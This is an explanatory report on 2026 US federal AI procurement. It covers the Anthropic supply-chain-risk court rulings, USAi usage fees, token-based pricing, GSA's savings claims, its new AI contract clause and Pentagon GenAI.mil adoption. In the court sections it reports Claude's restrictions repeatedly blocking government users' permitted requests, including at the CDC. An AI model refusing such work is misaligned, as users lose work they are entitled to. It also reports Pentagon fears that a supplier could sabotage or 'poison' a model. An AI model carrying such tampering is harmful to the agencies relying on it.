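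Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Anthropic could challenge the first designation, made under a defense procurement statute known as Section 3252, in a district court in California. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. could hear the challenge to the second, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

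On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's order and the first designation. On April 8, the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military purchases "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

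Lin issued her final ruling on August 27, and Nextgov/FCW covered it the next day. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, which violated the Fifth. She also found that the designation broke the statute and was arbitrary:

- Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition.
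- Nothing in the law let Hegseth order contractors to stop all business with the company.
- The Pentagon had to consider less drastic measures, but its records did not show that it had.
- Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced it. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

The government's account of the danger had also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had deployed it, the government's lawyers turned to the risk that the company might "poison" a future version. That is more technically plausible, because a supplier controls what it trains. But the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use, and the government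 did not explain in its records why those tests would miss the problem.

Lin declared the government's actions unlawful, set aside the first designation and the ban on contractors, and barred agencies from carrying out the president's directive, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She did not require anyone to buy Claude. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost one claim against HHS, NASA, Commerce, Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission because it had not shown that their removals were final. HHS's phrase "temporarily disabled" therefore had legal significance.

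Nextgov/FCW's headline, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026), refers to one designation, but the second was still in force. The Washington court upheld the second on September 25 by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Those judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

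The conflict is partly due to differences between the statutes. The 2018 law covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority decided that this required no hostile motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could turn an openly negotiated license term into a security risk.

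The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, and the statutes don't account for that disagreement. The majority thought it acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, while Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic's speech. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, since he demanded a change in terms rather than silence. Michael's memo supports Lin's, because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. The breadth of the punishment also supports her view, since the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without a government-wide ban.

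On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, which was still pending in November. In California, the government's appeal of the March injunction was still open in October. Clearinghouse's summary of the California case mentions no separate appeal of the August judgment.

In a separate dispute, the government imposed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers, as Nextgov/FCW's DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The order concerned who could use the models, not whether agencies could contract with Anthropic.

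### Which agencies returned to Claude

An April 2026 Nextgov/FCW story still listed Anthropic among USAi's suppliers, although GSA had removed it in February. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred agencies from enforcing the directive, and Lin had delayed its effect by only seven days. GSA could therefore have restored Claude in early April, but the list alone does not prove that it did, since reporters often reuse background paragraphs.

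There is stronger evidence that GSA reversed its other removal. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that the OneGov offer was available again by September and that Anthropic extended it to October 31. GSA and Anthropic then agreed on a discount for metered use, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (FedScoop, 2026).

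HHS is the clearest case of an agency that returned to Claude. It had given all its staff access in December 2025 and cut them off in March. In October it announced plans for a sole-source (noncompetitive) award to Anthropic to keep Claude running after the $1 deal expired (Bruce, 2026, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). A wider competition would follow (FedScoop, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). HHS had told staff in March that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available, so its wish to avoid a gap in access to Claude suggests that it did not regard them as full substitutes.

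State, Treasury and OPM had all dropped Claude in the spring. Lin's judgment set aside those removals, but the agencies remained free to choose other suppliers. The second designation still kept Claude out of the military's systems and its contractors' defense work. However, the military may not have cut off Anthropic completely. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

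## Usage fees and new contract terms in 2026

USAi, GSA's platform for trying several companies' models, was free to agencies when it opened in August 2025. In April 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported in *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* that agencies would have to pay for it from fiscal 2027, which began on October 1. The article cited GSA's new budget request and included an explanation from a GSA spokesperson.

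### USAi's fees

GSA planned a "cost-recoverable model", in which agencies pay the running costs of the services they use. Until then USAi had relied on the Federal Citizen Services Fund, which receives money from Congress and reimbursements from other agencies. The spokesperson said that fees would let GSA meet demand "without relying solely on appropriated funding". Agencies were already on a waiting list, and if the service stayed free, each one that joined would add to GSA's bill for models.

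Nextgov/FCW also noted that the division that runs USAi gets part of its money from a separate revolving fund. The fund must by law recover all its costs, but GSA has struggled to make it do so.

Fifteen agencies were using USAi in April, according to the budget request. MeriTalk, another trade site, reported that the number had passed 25 by June 11 and that GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop gave a newer count when they covered the fees that autumn.

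GSA introduced the fees a month early, on September 1, when it changed the price on its website to a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", as Dille reported for MeriTalk. An agency therefore pays GSA for the platform and covers the cost of the models its staff use. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA did not respond when FedScoop asked for specifics. GSA's price list still gave no amount in late November.

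At a webinar in October, Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, argued that USAi was worth paying for. He said GSA would do "most of the boring work" of buying, testing and authorizing models, which would save each agency months, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). This would most help an agency with no approved chatbot, since one that already has ChatGPT would mainly gain a choice of models.

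Searches for this coverage are complicated by the similar names of GSA's USAi and (US)AI, a Maryland firm that sells a product called the Intelligent Computing Platform and has no part in USAi. The firm was the first small business to get a direct OneGov contract, with discounts through September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

### From flat fees to tokens

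The $1 offers were also ending. On September 10, GSA announced that OpenAI would replace its flat fee with token-based pricing, which charges by the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model reads and writes. GSA said agencies would get 50% off from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028, with no minimum order. OpenAI also waived a license fee, which it said was $15 per user per month.

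GSA promised "stable, discounted pricing", but its release gives only the discount percentage, not the price per token. OpenAI's page limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage". That probably means use of OpenAI's own service, so an agency that uses the same models through another company's cloud should check whether it qualifies.

Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month, to October 31. Nextgov/FCW reported this as *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026), and FedScoop later repeated "$1 per user", but the $1 actually covered a whole agency. On October 27, GSA announced a 40% discount on tokens for Claude.

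Google kept its flat fee but moved the end date twice. The offer was due to end on September 30, then on November 15, and by late November it ran to February 2027. These were the prices on GSA's list as of November 25:

| Product | Price | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| USAi | Platform fee plus usage costs | No date given |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
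| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government Teams (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

State, local and tribal governments can also use the two token discounts. The list made Claude available to all federal agencies, but the remaining supply-chain risk designation kept it out of military systems.

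### What 1,000 users might cost

Before the $1 offer, ChatGPT Enterprise cost $191 per user per year on the Multiple Award Schedule, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, compared with $1 under the offer.

Under token pricing, an agency pays the list price for each token it uses, less any discount. The figures below are assumptions, not OpenAI's prices or any agency's records. The list price is $5 per million tokens, averaged over text read and written, and the year has 240 working days. A light user has about ten short exchanges a day, which use 15,000 tokens. A heavy user runs coding agents that repeatedly reread long files and use 2 million tokens a day. After the 50% discount, a light user costs $9 a year and a heavy user $1,200.

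| Pricing | Users | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| $191 per user | 1,000 of any kind | $191,000 |
| $1 per agency | 1,000 of any kind | $1 |
| Tokens at 50% off | 1,000 light | $9,000 |
| Tokens at 50% off | 900 light, 100 heavy | $128,100 |
| Tokens at 50% off | 800 light, 200 heavy | $247,200 |

The bill rises 27-fold across the last three rows even though the discount stays the same, because a discount lowers the price of each token but doesn't limit how many tokens people use. If an agency's use doubles, a 50% discount only brings its bill back to what it would have paid at full price before. With Anthropic's 40% discount, that happens once use grows by two thirds.

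Usage fees can keep rising unless a spending limit caps them. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption, because costs "can grow quickly". Anthropic sells agencies usage in fixed amounts with a "hard not-to-exceed cap", according to its *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government*. An agency that reaches its cap in July must find more money or ration the tool until the new fiscal year.

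GSA argues that agencies should pay by use instead of buying a license for everyone, since many people will hardly use it. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, told a conference in May that usage data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users, MeriTalk reported. The first token row shows how much an agency of light users could save compared with buying $191 licenses.

The same gap makes the bill hard to predict. The analyst firm Gartner warned that suppliers are not open enough about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, wrote that a small group of power users "can drive a disproportionate share of costs", as FedScoop reported. In the example with 100 heavy users, those users account for 94% of the bill. Whitman said that use through an API "can get out of hand real quick" and that agencies should control it centrally.

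Token pricing therefore suits an agency that knows how its staff use AI and can limit that use. Agencies could have learned how their staff use AI during the year of $1 pricing, but only if they kept records. Those that did not will partly be guessing what their first year of metered use will cost.

### The $1.6 billion in savings

GSA defends OneGov largely by citing the savings it claims. In August, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, told an industry forum that OneGov had saved about $1.62 billion, of which about $1.4 billion came from limited-time AI discounts. Nextgov/FCW reported this in a story that its sister site Washington Technology also ran, as *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). The headline stated the savings as fact, but the article attributed the figure to Smeltzer. She thought the total might be too low because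 some agencies had used OneGov prices to bargain on their own contracts. She also said that prices "will eventually increase".

GSA's total had grown from $800 million in March to $1.1 billion in April and $1.68 billion in September. The September total equals about 2% of federal spending on information technology in fiscal 2024, which was more than $82 billion, according to GSA (2026).

To calculate the savings, GSA had to estimate what agencies would have paid without the AI deals, but neither the Nextgov/FCW story nor GSA's September release explains how it did so. According to the release, the deals expanded access to about 3.5 million employees, so the claimed savings of $1.4 billion come to $400 per employee. At the old ChatGPT price, a year's license for all of them would have cost about $670 million, less than half the claimed savings. GSA must therefore have counted several products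 per person, more expensive products or more than one year.

Estimated savings depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose an agency had paid for 500 ChatGPT users at $191 each, then gave 5,000 people access for a total of $1. Its spending fell by about $95,500, but its savings would be about $955,000 if measured against the list price for all 5,000. The larger figure is the list-price value of what the agency received, though the agency had never chosen to pay that price for most of those people.

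MeriTalk reported Lynch's statement that "about 90% of the spend that was happening" had been taken out, which implies that GSA was measuring real cuts. That is hard to believe of the AI portion. Most of the generative AI uses that GAO counted in 2024 were still planned or in progress, so agencies were probably not spending more than a billion dollars a year on such tools. The $1.4 billion probably reflects the size of the discounts rather than money returned to agencies' budgets.

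### The contract clause

The September agreement with OpenAI incorporated GSA's AI terms and conditions, which the agency was still revising for contracts in general. GSA had released the first draft of those terms on March 6 in a routine update to the Multiple Award Schedule, outside the normal rulemaking process, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. Contractors had until March 20 to comment. The draft also covered AI that contractors used in their own work for the government, the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *AI for GSA Contractors*. It could therefore have applied to a consultant who used a chatbot to draft a report.

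GSA published a second draft in June and received more than 75 comments. It then issued the clause around October 1 as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, had to use it in new contracts from October 19 and could add it to existing ones. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described the main terms:

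- **Scope.** The clause applies when the government buys AI, including AI features in document and productivity software. It generally leaves out tools that a contractor uses only internally.
- **Data.** Cloud hosts, support staff and similar providers may see government data only as far as the contract requires. Protection extends to "government usage context", meaning information that exists because an agency used AI and that reveals how the government works. A log with a sudden run of questions about one foreign port could qualify, even if no single question is sensitive.
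- **Changes to the model.** The supplier has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse.
- **Testing and suspension.** The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time.
- **Termination.** If the government ends an order because the supplier failed to perform, the supplier's share of the shutdown costs cannot exceed 25% of the order's value.

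Most of the changes since June helped suppliers, but the change to the suspension terms did not. The June draft allowed the government to suspend a model only until the supplier fixed the problem.

The March draft would also have set new terms on the government's right to use AI, according to the law blog Subject to Inquiry (2026). This issue divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. Will's account of the October clause includes no such term, and the right to suspend a model does not determine what a supplier may forbid.

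The argument over "unbiased AI principles" began with a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only models that follow them. Suppliers objected that they could not guarantee a model's neutrality. The October clause instead calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah".

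Suppliers must still provide documentation tied to the principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared officials could use the phrase to reject a supplier whose answers they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, saw the same risk but thought the shorter wording left less room for political pressure. Officials who can suspend a model at any time have considerable leverage, even if the standard is only "reasonable efforts".

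Open models raised a different problem, because a company may publish one without ever dealing with its users. The June draft would have required contractors to pass some obligations on to the publisher. The chipmaker Nvidia argued that a publisher that never receives government data could not meet those obligations, so the rule would shut out open models. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it did not control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

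GSA largely accepted Nvidia's point. Contractors now pass the obligations on only to subcontractors that handle government data. They also need not pass on the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose makers publish the design, code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Models with only their weights published do not qualify for that exception, and many well-known open models, including Meta's Llama, come without their training data. Palantir's complaint still partly applies, because the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

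### Use and benefit

The largest user counts come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In July, Nextgov/FCW reported that the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026). The trade site ExecutiveGov attributed the 1.7 million figure to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief (Edwards, 2026), so both accounts depend on the department's own count.

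The figures for September conflict. James Mazol, a senior research official, said on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that about 500,000 seemed to use it almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Two days later, Nextgov/FCW reported a top official's figure of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Weekly users cannot outnumber total users, so Mazol may have been repeating July's total, or the two officials may have counted different things.

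Even an accurate user count can include people who tried the tool only once. In May, the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine (2026). That averages roughly 44 prompts per user over more than five months, or about two a week. Some people used the tool every day, so many others must have used it very little.

In June, Nextgov/FCW reported that ChatGPT would reach GenAI.mil in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026), but the Pentagon didn't announce the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok until August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). More models and users also require more computing. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and wanted to reduce the cost by using smaller models where they were good enough.

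There is much less evidence of benefit. Fortune (2026) quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that AI could take five hours to draft a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. According to the Pentagon's AI website, staff have cut many tasks "from months to days". Neither claim comes with a measurement, and Michael's figure doesn't show how long people spent checking the draft. GSA has published user comments about USAi, such as "It makes my work leaner and quicker".

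These accounts are believable for drafting and summarizing, but they come from officials promoting the tools and from users GSA chose to quote. A proper test would give similar tasks to staff with and without the tool, then compare total time, including checking, and remaining errors. Whitman was franker than most about the lack of such evidence. At the May conference, he said that "fundamentally, we don't know" what return the government gets from giving everyone a chatbot.
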